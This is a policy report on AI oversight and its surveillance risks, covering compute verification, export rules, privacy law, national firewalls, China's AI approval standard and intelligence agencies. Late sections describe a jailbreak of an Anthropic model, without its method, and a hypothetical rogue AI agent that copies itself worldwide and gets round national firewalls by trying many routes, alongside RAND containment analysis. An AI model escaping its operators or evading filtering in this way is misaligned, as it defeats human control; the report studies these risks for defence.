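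Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near future than Harack and colleagues because they assume that governments will give inspectors extensive access, which can often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that an agreement may have to cover secret military computing, where governments would be much less willing to admit inspectors. They judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today.

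The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same specialists contributed to several of them. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report with Harack and colleagues. Baker, Harack and Scher all took part in the UN board's expert discussion, and Cankaya thanks Baker and Scher for comments. The field is still small. A workshop in May on ways for outsiders to obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems brought together over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

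The time needed also depends on the agreement. If countries banned all large-scale training, inspectors would only have to check that data centres ran permitted models. If some training were allowed, they would have to distinguish legal runs from illegal ones. Lui (2026) considers the second task harder but warns, in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, against putting nearly all the effort into the first.

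A complete shutdown would be even easier to check, because a data centre that is switched off uses very little electricity. The December reviewer thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools for checking compliance would let data centres reopen for permitted work. On this view, countries would give up much less under an agreement, because they could keep the AI services they already use.

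The outlook is worse for rules about AI in weapons. Harack and colleagues think that even after five years of work, countries would have only a limited ability to verify compliance with them. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions is one such rule.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments can agree on a limit but still disagree on how to check it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) uses nuclear agreements as a case study of this problem. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a dispute in early 1963 between the United States and the Soviet Union, which were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so foreign inspectors would have to visit some sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but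 the United States wanted seven.

According to Daley, neither number came from a technical expert. Each government had made a political judgment about how much doubt it could accept, and both knew that inspections created opportunities for espionage. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which would have needed inspections.

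If one of 100 suspicious tremors in a year were a secret test, inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 7 per cent chance with seven. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious sites. But seismology can't determine whether either chance is high enough, because that depends on what a country would gain from a secret test and lose by getting caught.

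Negotiators on AI would face similar choices about how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly. Opponents of an agreement could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is hopeless. Daley also describes a cycle in which a country that fears spying restricts inspectors' access. The other side then doubts its compliance more and demands more access, which increases the fear.

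Joint technical work might slow this cycle. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI researchers should also test their methods before governments settle into fixed positions, and should do so much faster than that group did.

The comparison with nuclear arms control has limits. Instruments in other countries can detect the shock waves from a nuclear test. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles with identical first stages, only one of which was banned. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI model would escalate a war. A limit on compute also restricts capability less as algorithms improve.

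Some nuclear agreements were possible partly because each side accepted that it could not escape the other's weapons. But a country that expects a lasting advantage from being first with advanced AI has less reason to accept monitoring. Daley's argument applies only if both countries care more about being warned of what the other is doing than about being able to surprise it.

Inspectors of AI training have one advantage over inspectors of nuclear tests, because training can take months while a nuclear explosion is over almost at once. If inspectors discovered a secret 90-day run on day 30, they could demand that it stop, but by day 100 the operator might already have copied the finished model.

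## How oversight data can become surveillance data

Many records that could help enforce rules about AI also contain information about people. The table lists the main kinds from least to most intrusive, based on how much they reveal and how many people they cover.

| Record | What it contains | What it can show about people |
|---|---|---|
| Compute totals | Chip-hours, operations, dates | How large a customer's project was and when it ran |
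| Chip location | Where a chip is and who bought it | Where a company keeps its computers |
| Customer identity checks | Names, addresses, payments, owners | Who rents computing power and who is behind them |
| Reports of suspicious users | A user's identity, part of a conversation, the reason for concern | What one person asked, presented as a possible crime |
| Logs of prompts and answers | Everything users typed and the model replied | The health, beliefs, relationships and plans of every user |

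Cloud companies already count chip-hours because they bill for them. A regulator who sees a total of 6.9 million chip-hours can work out that the customer could have trained a model above the EU threshold, but not the model's purpose.

Chip location data is also fairly impersonal while the chips stay in data centres. The timing check from the previous section would locate a chip to within about 750 kilometres, enough to show that a chip sold in Kuala Lumpur hasn't gone to Beijing. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position to within about 20 metres roughly every two minutes. Chip tracking would become much more personal if governments extended it to laptops, which move with their owners.

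Identity checks link data on computing use to named customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. According to Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, each report would have included the customer's name, address, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify internet connections. The draft didn't explain how a cloud company would judge what a model could do, and Lu points out that this omission could lead companies to examine customers' data.

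Reports of suspicious users cover fewer people but can do them more harm. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 want help with a mass killing. A program that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others would flag 99 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. Employees could discard most of the false alarms before anything reached the police, but only by reading the flagged users' conversations.

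A full log holds every conversation, including those that raised no concern. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) notes that location records reveal someone's associations only when investigators combine many of them, while a conversation with an AI system can expose intimate thoughts directly.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies have needed a licence to buy the most advanced American chips, but it was less clear whether they could rent them in a third country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's export-control rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that the supplier knows will provide a large amount of computing to a company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule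 also covers companies based elsewhere if their ultimate parent company is in one of those places.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's top speed and the length of the numbers it works with. TechCrunch estimates that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*. At the speed and 40 per cent use assumed in earlier examples, 750 chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, less than a quarter of the EU threshold.

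To show that they don't need a licence, suppliers need evidence about the data centre's customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the agency expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including checks for indirect ownership. If the data centre won't provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers customers who train or provide models for a restricted company. A data centre therefore has to find out who signs the contract, who benefits from the work and where the ultimate parent is, as Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises.

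A Thai hospital group with no connection to China might have to document its shareholders under this system, because a data centre can't identify restricted companies without checking its other customers too. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. Data centres that were serving restricted companies before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

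The rule mostly does not cover the content of customers' work. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or posts. But Legal 500 notes that the exemption excludes systems that incorporate generative models and comes with reporting duties, so a company that relies on it has to disclose something about what it is running.

The Bureau of Industry and Security lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation" among the threats that justify the rule. Disinformation is a much looser category than the others, and a future government could stretch it to cover its critics.

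The agency's own power may also have grown. It previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the agency had supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently believing it needed one.

### Four steps from one purpose to another

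Function creep is the use of data or powers for purposes other than the one that justified them. It can happen without anyone planning it, and each step can have a good reason.

The process begins when a company collects data for oversight. For example, a cloud company asks a business customer who its owners are, because the government wants to keep advanced computing from Chinese firms. The company then keeps the answer in case an auditor asks for it. American export rules have long required businesses to keep records for five years. Next, another agency gains legal access to the file, perhaps while investigating tax evasion, because requesting an existing file is easier than collecting the information itself. Finally, somebody finds a new use for the file, such as comparing it with a list of charities that receive foreign money. A government that censors could use it to look for customers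 running unapproved models, and an intelligence agency could combine it with other bulk data.

Google's Location History went through all four steps. Google collected the data for a service that many people used as a personal journal, and kept it on its own servers. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and the police, who had no suspect, used the data to look for one. They obtained a warrant for the location of every phone within 150 metres from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Google eventually identified three users to the police, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged.

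That use may have helped solve a serious crime, and many people would support it. They might also support the expansion of the Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 law that required American banks to keep records and report large transactions. Congress passed it to help investigators detect money laundering and strengthened it after the September 2001 attacks to track terrorists' money. The danger is that customers who agreed to the original purpose have no say in the later ones.

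Deleting oversight data, or never collecting it centrally, keeps it from becoming surveillance data. Google now stores Location History on users' phones, so it has none to give the police when they ask for a list of everyone who was near a crime scene.

### Records held by a third party

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches people's homes, papers or belongings. In 1970s cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers, the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

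Lu argues that the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect a cloud provider's records of a customer's name, payment details and how much computing they bought. These records resemble dialled numbers, because the provider uses them in its ordinary business. But the amendment probably does protect training data and models that the customer has encrypted, since encryption works like a lock on a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr rejected that comparison in 2001, arguing that encryption is more like writing in code or a foreign language, which never created a right to privacy.

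The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a company can search its own customers' files. But if the law forces a company to search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. The American law on child sexual abuse images avoids this problem by requiring companies to report the images they find without requiring them to look. De Mello Barreto suggests that lawmakers could use this law as a model for reporting AI misuse, but warns that some companies might then choose not to look.

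Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has viewed. Lu cites two courts on each side. A chatbot company that relied on software to flag conversations would face this question constantly.

A law could instead require AI companies to keep certain records, as the Bank Secrecy Act does for banks. The Supreme Court upheld that act in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to get the records and the records covered specific kinds of transaction. De Mello Barreto thinks courts might demand stronger protection for conversations with AI, because these are so revealing and because people may soon find AI hard to avoid at work.

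Freedom of speech may set a further limit. Lu argues that forcing a cloud company to write software that breaks its own encryption would compel it to express a message it rejects. Apple raised a similar objection in 2016, when the FBI wanted help opening a dead attacker's iPhone, but the court never ruled on it because the FBI unlocked the phone another way.

Lu and de Mello Barreto both wrote before *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that the police had conducted a search by obtaining Chatrie's location data. The Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine, even though Google held the data and the police obtained data covering only a short period. It compared the data to emails and documents that a user reasonably regards as his own, wherever he stores them.

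In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) draw a test from the decision, under which records keep their protection if they are highly sensitive and the customer didn't share them for the company to see and use. A count of chip-hours would probably fail both parts of the test. An identity check would probably fail the second, because the customer submits the information for the company to examine.

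Prompts are a harder case. They can be as private as any email, and most users don't expect an employee to read them. But users send them for the company's system to process, and the terms of service may allow staff to review them. Those terms could become more important if other judges follow Justice Neil Gorsuch, who treats location history as the user's property in a separate opinion. National Law Review's *Chatrie + the Shrinking Third-Party Doctrine* (2026) explains that under his approach, courts would consider contracts, among other things, to decide who controls the data. Mondaq's *The Fourth Amendment Moves To The Cloud* reports that the justices are divided over how far protection extends beyond location data.

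A warrant requirement limits access to data but not its collection. If a company keeps ten years of conversations, a judge can authorise a search of all ten. The Fourth Amendment also offers little protection to foreigners abroad. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the amendment did not cover a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico, so many of the customers affected by the November rule could not rely on it.

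### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

Requiring warrants makes sense if society can tolerate missing some crimes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers a world that could not tolerate this. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, physics might have allowed anybody to build a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a source of electricity.

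Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes in important ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population, or halving world output for more than a decade. The hypothesis concerns a world with these features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
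- No authority can reliably solve the most serious coordination problems among states.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Suppose 100 people a year try to use such a weapon and the police have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance that nobody succeeds that year is only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, the police would need about a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt. Ordinary policing would miss far too many attempts because it investigates people after something has drawn attention to them.

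Bostrom describes a system that might be sufficient. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would analyse the recordings continuously, and officials would step in when it detected something suspicious. This would record more than even the logs at the bottom of the table, because it would also cover what people do away from a computer.

Bostrom warns that such surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion and let an intolerant majority control every part of life. Even a system its builders never intended to switch on would be dangerous, because someone else might use it. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true or recommend building this system now. He also discusses other responses, such as slowing the development of particular dangerous technologies, but doubts that a general halt to technology is realistic.

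In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian world government could last far longer than past dictatorships, because it would have no foreign rivals and could use new technology to watch its citizens. He thought people who feared catastrophe might help create such a government. On this view, total surveillance replaces one risk of permanent disaster with another.

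Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021) criticises research on existential risk for treating technological progress as more or less inevitable. If societies have more choice than that research assumes, refusing to develop a particular weapon may be easier than watching everyone who might use it. The argument for universal surveillance also assumes that people can cause destruction without needing anything scarce. If a biological weapon required synthetic DNA from a laboratory supplier, screening orders for it would cover far fewer people than recording everyone's conversations.

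### What falling costs do to a threshold

AI could bring Bostrom's scenario closer if dangerous capabilities become cheap. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. If that continued, a threshold meant to catch the same capability after *t* years would have to be

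10²⁶ / 3ᵗ FLOP,

starting from the 10²⁶ in California's frontier AI law. The table uses the same chips as before, running for 90 days, and an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

| Years from now | Compute needed | Chips needed | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | $140 million |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | $46 million |
| 3 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | $5 million |
| 5 | 4 × 10²³ | 130 | $570,000 |

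Only a few companies can easily spend $140 million on one training run. Thousands of businesses, universities and wealthy individuals could spend $570,000, and cheaper or faster chips would increase that number. In about three and a half years, the November rule's limit of about 750 chips would also become too loose to catch this capability.

The rate is uncertain. The same researchers gave a range of about 5 to 14 months for each halving, which would put the five-year threshold between about 2 × 10²² and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Past improvements in predicting text also may not show how quickly the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill falls.

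A falling threshold changes the kind of oversight as well as the number of people under it. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 32,000 chips use 48 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice. The 130 chips use about 200 kilowatts, less than many supermarkets use. Regulators could not rely on satellites or power records to find that training run, so they would need the identities of many more customers. Many of those customers would be using the same number of chips for harmless work, and regulators might ask to see the work itself to tell which customers those were. A government could therefore move down the first table without deciding to watch the public.

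MIRI's draft agreement would start monitoring at 10²² FLOP, which about three of these chips could reach in 90 days. A threshold that low would immediately affect small research groups.

### Watching the frontier while building defences

Governments don't have to lower the threshold every year. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that developers with the most compute will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. Overseers can concentrate on those few developers, learn what is coming and prepare before it spreads. Under the threefold assumption, a group with 1/243 of the leader's compute would be five years behind (3⁵ = 243), and one with 1/27 would be three years behind.

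The time would go into protections that work against any attacker. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the broader case for speeding up defensive technologies such as secure software, better vaccines and cleaner indoor air. Secure software makes a hospital safer from attackers nobody has identified, without the police having to read their messages.

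This approach keeps most people out of the records, but the lag disappears if the leading developer publishes its model's weights or a thief copies them. Frontier oversight would therefore have to include preventing theft and deciding which weights are too dangerous to publish. A five-year warning might be ample for a cyberattack, since companies can often repair a software flaw within weeks, but far too short for an engineered virus, since fitting most of the world's buildings with better ventilation could take decades.

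## National firewalls and state approval of AI models

Governments can also control AI at their borders by blocking foreign AI services, deciding which models companies may launch at home, or stopping foreigners from using models built at home. China uses the first two controls together, and the United States tried the third for 18 days in June 2026. Enforcing any of these controls requires finding out what people send over the internet or who they are.

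### How a national firewall works

When someone opens a website, their computer looks up the site's numerical address on a name server, then exchanges small packets of data with that address. If the site is abroad, the packets cross the border through a limited number of networks, where a government can install equipment to interfere with them.

| Method | What the equipment reads | How it blocks | What its records can show |
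|---|---|---|---|
| Address blocking | The numerical address | Discards the packets | Which servers someone contacted, and when |
| Interfering with name look-ups | The name of the site | Returns a false address or none | Which sites someone tried to visit |
| Traffic inspection | The contents or pattern of the packets | Cuts or slows the connection | Unencrypted pages, and attempts to get round the firewall |

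Address blocking takes few resources but is imprecise, because many sites can share an address. In 2018 Russia tried to stop the messaging app Telegram by blocking millions of addresses, many of them belonging to Amazon and Google. This disrupted unrelated businesses, and Telegram kept working. Interfering with look-ups is more precise, but a user who already knows a site's numerical address doesn't need to look it up.

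Traffic inspection closes some of these gaps. Most sites now encrypt their pages, but the first message of an encrypted connection usually shows the site's name, and the message's format can reveal which program sent it. Inspection equipment can use such clues to recognise a virtual private network (VPN), which hides users' destinations by sending their traffic through another computer, often abroad.

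All three methods have to identify what someone is trying to reach before blocking it, and recording that takes little extra work. An internet provider can usually match the record to a subscriber's name. A firewall can therefore produce a list of people who tried to read a banned newspaper, including those it blocked.

China has the best-known national firewall. GFW Report's *Geedge & MESA Leak* describes the "Great Firewall" as an umbrella term for several censorship systems involving permanent government agencies and outside contractors. One contractor, Geedge Networks, has also built provincial systems independent of the national one, according to Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System*.

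### A firewall that other governments can buy

About 100,000 internal Geedge documents leaked in 2024, and journalists and researchers from groups including Amnesty International and the Tor Project spent almost a year reviewing them. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports their finding that Geedge had exported a toolset similar to the Great Firewall. In September 2025 activists published a second leak of some 600 gigabytes. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, says these files include source code and field-test reports, and reveal Geedge's relationship with a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

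The customers include Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, according to Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship. Tom's Hardware reports that much of the leaked software inspects traffic, detects VPNs and logs full sessions. A government that buys the system to block websites can therefore also use it to watch the people who visit them. InterSecLab, which studied the documents, says such exports help governments "monitor and control their own networks" and that the Chinese companies learn from each installation.

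In Pakistan, Geedge reportedly reused equipment left behind by Sandvine, a Western supplier that had pulled out. Lantern concludes that when Western companies leave, Chinese ones fill the gap. One case can't establish a general pattern, but it shows that filtering hardware can stay in use after its supplier leaves. Lantern also cites measurements showing that Psiphon, another tool for avoiding censorship, was barely usable in Myanmar from June 2024 to March 2025. That is consistent with a working firewall, though the measurements alone can't show whose equipment was responsible.

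A government once needed years of engineering to build a system like this. According to Lantern's summary of InterSecLab's report, a government can now sign a contract for one and also benefit from the Chinese laboratory's later research.

### How China approves an AI service

The firewall makes China's approval of domestic AI more effective, because without it people could freely use ChatGPT and ignore the limits on Chinese chatbots. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. It then files the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Filing works much like licensing, because the company cannot launch until the regulator accepts the filing.

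The Interim Measures are quite general, and technical standards supply the detail. China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration issued the current standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists it as only a recommended standard. But according to the standard's introduction, it supports filing, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it.

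The company first samples each source of training data, both before and after collecting from it, and rejects any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters the remaining data, builds a keyword list and several banks of test questions, and tests the model's answers.

| Stage | Size of the check | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | 4,000 items by hand; 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand; 98% by software |
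| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates | Covers at least 17 listed risks |
| Ordinary answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The sizes are minimums. The 90 per cent requirement is in the body of the standard, and the other figures in the table come from an appendix of reference methods. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the English translation, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

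The pass marks are averages, so a model can fail completely on one subject and still pass. Suppose the 500 questions it must refuse include 20 about terrorism, the minimum number. A random test of 300 would include about 12 of those 20. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would refuse 96 per cent of the questions, enough to pass that test.

### Safety and political speech in one test

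The 31 risks mix ordinary dangers with political speech, and the standard adds some checks on the software itself.

| Concern | Examples from the standard |
|---|---|
| Harm to people | Promoting terrorism or violence; discrimination; invading privacy; endangering someone's health |
| Faults in the software | Hidden backdoors in the model; vulnerabilities in open-source code |
| Political speech | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system; harming the national image |
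| Could be either | False and harmful information; undermining social stability; endangering national security |

The appendix lists terrorism, pornography and subversion under one heading, content that violates "the socialist core values concept". It requires at least 200 keywords for each item under that heading and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but sets no minimum for privacy or health. Engineers use the same software to filter bomb recipes and calls for multi-party elections.

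A model must also answer questions about China's political system, history, image and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics. Because the answers have to avoid the listed risks, the company has to train the model to talk about Chinese history in a way the regulator accepts.

The standard's list of 31 risks omits some dangers that worry AI safety researchers, including biological weapons and a system escaping its operators' control, though a regulator could treat help with a weapon as a threat to national security. The standard also covers only services to the public, so it doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

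Monitoring continues after launch. The standard requires providers to scan what users type and to suspend service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden material. If a model runs on a phone or laptop, the device must keep safety logs and be able to upload them or export them locally. This rule could weaken the privacy that running a model on one's own device normally provides. The standard also includes some protections for users, such as requiring that they be able to turn off the use of their conversations for training in no more than four clicks.

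CNCERT, which GFW Report lists among the agencies behind the firewall, helped draft the standard. Other drafters included a research institute of the police ministry, several universities, and companies that must comply with the standard, such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. These differences were smaller on less sensitive questions, so it is unlikely that the Chinese models were simply worse. The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the approval tests, because a model trained on Chinese websites also learns from text that censors have shaped.

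These limits can remain in a model used abroad, but users can sometimes remove them. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects censored in China.

### Bans on foreign AI services

Democracies have also restricted foreign AI services, usually with narrower aims. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data because it considered the company's answers about how it used the data inadequate. In February DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea while it dealt with similar concerns, and resumed them in April. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices.

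The Australian ban is the easiest to enforce without watching the public, because the government owns the devices. Removing an app from a national app store also requires little surveillance, but it doesn't affect people who already have the app or can use the website. To stop them, a government would need internet providers to block the service using some of the firewall methods above.

Open-weight models are hard to keep out of a country, even with a firewall. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, so a traveller could carry it across a border on a portable drive.

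Companies also restrict access to AI models by country. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. Like the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, this policy depends on checking who owns each customer.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Fable is a version of the more powerful Mythos with extra safeguards. Anthropic had launched it publicly three days earlier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*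 (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026).

American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a kind of export. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export control powers in this way.

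Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone, including Americans, and said it had to do so to ensure compliance. An internet address can suggest which country a user is in but not the user's citizenship. To serve only Americans, a company that sells subscriptions online would have to collect passports or similar documents, which it could hardly do in one evening. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC (2026).

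The government acted after a trusted partner reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that it said gave users the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*). Experts say Mythos can exploit software vulnerabilities at an unprecedented pace. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

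In late June the Commerce Department let some approved organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports, without quoting the letter, that Anthropic had promised to tell the government about malicious activity involving its models, and that the department kept the right to restore the controls. It also cites an unnamed source who said Anthropic had added a safeguard against the jailbreak.

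If that source is right, the eventual remedy was a technical fix that applied to every user. The order may have allowed time to develop it, which matters if the jailbreak was as serious as the government thought. But nationality is a poor indicator of who is dangerous. Even if it had worked exactly as written, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while locking out a Canadian engineer whose job was to make it safer.

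### Could a rogue AI agent justify network filtering?

If an AI agent copied itself onto computers around the world, governments might want to cut its connections. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers whether the United States could do this by shutting down the whole internet. He examines three ways:

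- **Routing.** Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew those announcements at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. But most of these networks are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.
- **Name look-ups.** Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of the naming system, and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. Most look-ups would probably fail after a day without the root servers. But an agent could store numerical addresses and never need a look-up.
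- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. There are over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables, though, along with satellites and private links.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable. Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the agent, and people would then have to coordinate its removal offline. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and emergency services would lose connections they depend on.

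His paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as dividing a network into separate parts, and doesn't assess national firewalls. A firewall would do less damage than a shutdown, and might block an agent that used a few known servers. But a capable agent could get around it with the methods people use to evade censorship. If the agent could try 20 independent routes across a border, and the firewall had a 95 per cent chance of blocking each one, the chance of blocking them all would be 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent. A firewall also can't remove copies of the agent that are already inside the country.

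Traffic records might help more with identifying who was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, so they considered rapid identification essential. Many also thought present capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread that widely.

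This is a reason to keep some records of network traffic. But investigators could start with records from AI developers and data centres, where the agents run, before looking at what the public does online. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) likewise recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures. For example, a developer can let a test agent contact only a short list of approved computers, using a network filter that inspects only the agent's traffic.

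### When border controls are defensible

Border controls give some power to countries that have little influence over frontier developers. Italy can't inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou, but it can refuse to let a service handle Italians' data until the company explains what it does with the data. Requiring approval before release can also prevent harm, while a fine can only punish it afterwards. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI also want tests before deployment, and China already has a procedure for testing AI services before they reach the public.

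That procedure would also be easy for a government to misuse. Once companies need permission to launch a model, officials can forbid another subject just by adding questions to a test. China's list already ends its political section with "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". A democracy could reduce this risk by listing specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, in a statute and letting companies challenge a refusal in court. Neither safeguard would help much under a government that controlled both the legislature and the courts.

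A firewall is harder to defend as a precaution against AI. A capable agent might well get around it, but it works against ordinary people, most of whom won't try 20 routes to reach a banned website. The equipment would also remain after the emergency. To prepare for a rogue agent, a government could instead arrange to disconnect particular data centres, which wouldn't require reading anyone's messages.

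## Intelligence agencies as overseers and users of AI

A government that wanted to disconnect a data centre in an emergency would need to know what was running there, and some of the evidence might be secret. Intelligence agencies are well placed for this work because their staff already hold security clearances. A new AI regulator might wait months for its first employees to be cleared, and it would have to compete with AI companies for engineers. In 2023 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks, opened a centre for AI security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies on defending themselves against hackers, is part of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart.

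Intelligence agencies can also learn things about foreign AI programmes that a domestic regulator can't, such as the location of an undeclared data centre. *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, recommends that the agencies assess technology trends and help slow rivals' progress in fields such as AI.

But the agencies want AI for their own work too. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI+ Intelligence* argues that they need it to keep up, because intelligence collection is growing faster than human analysts can process it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *AI and the Future of National Intelligence* advised American agencies to automate each kind of intelligence work and then merge the results into one continuous stream of analysis.

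An intelligence agency that both oversees and uses AI has a conflict of interest. If it finds that a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, telling software companies what to repair may be safest for the public, but the agency may prefer to keep the discovery secret and use it against foreign targets. The NSA has faced this choice with ordinary software. It reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before telling Microsoft. In 2017 hackers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and other attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

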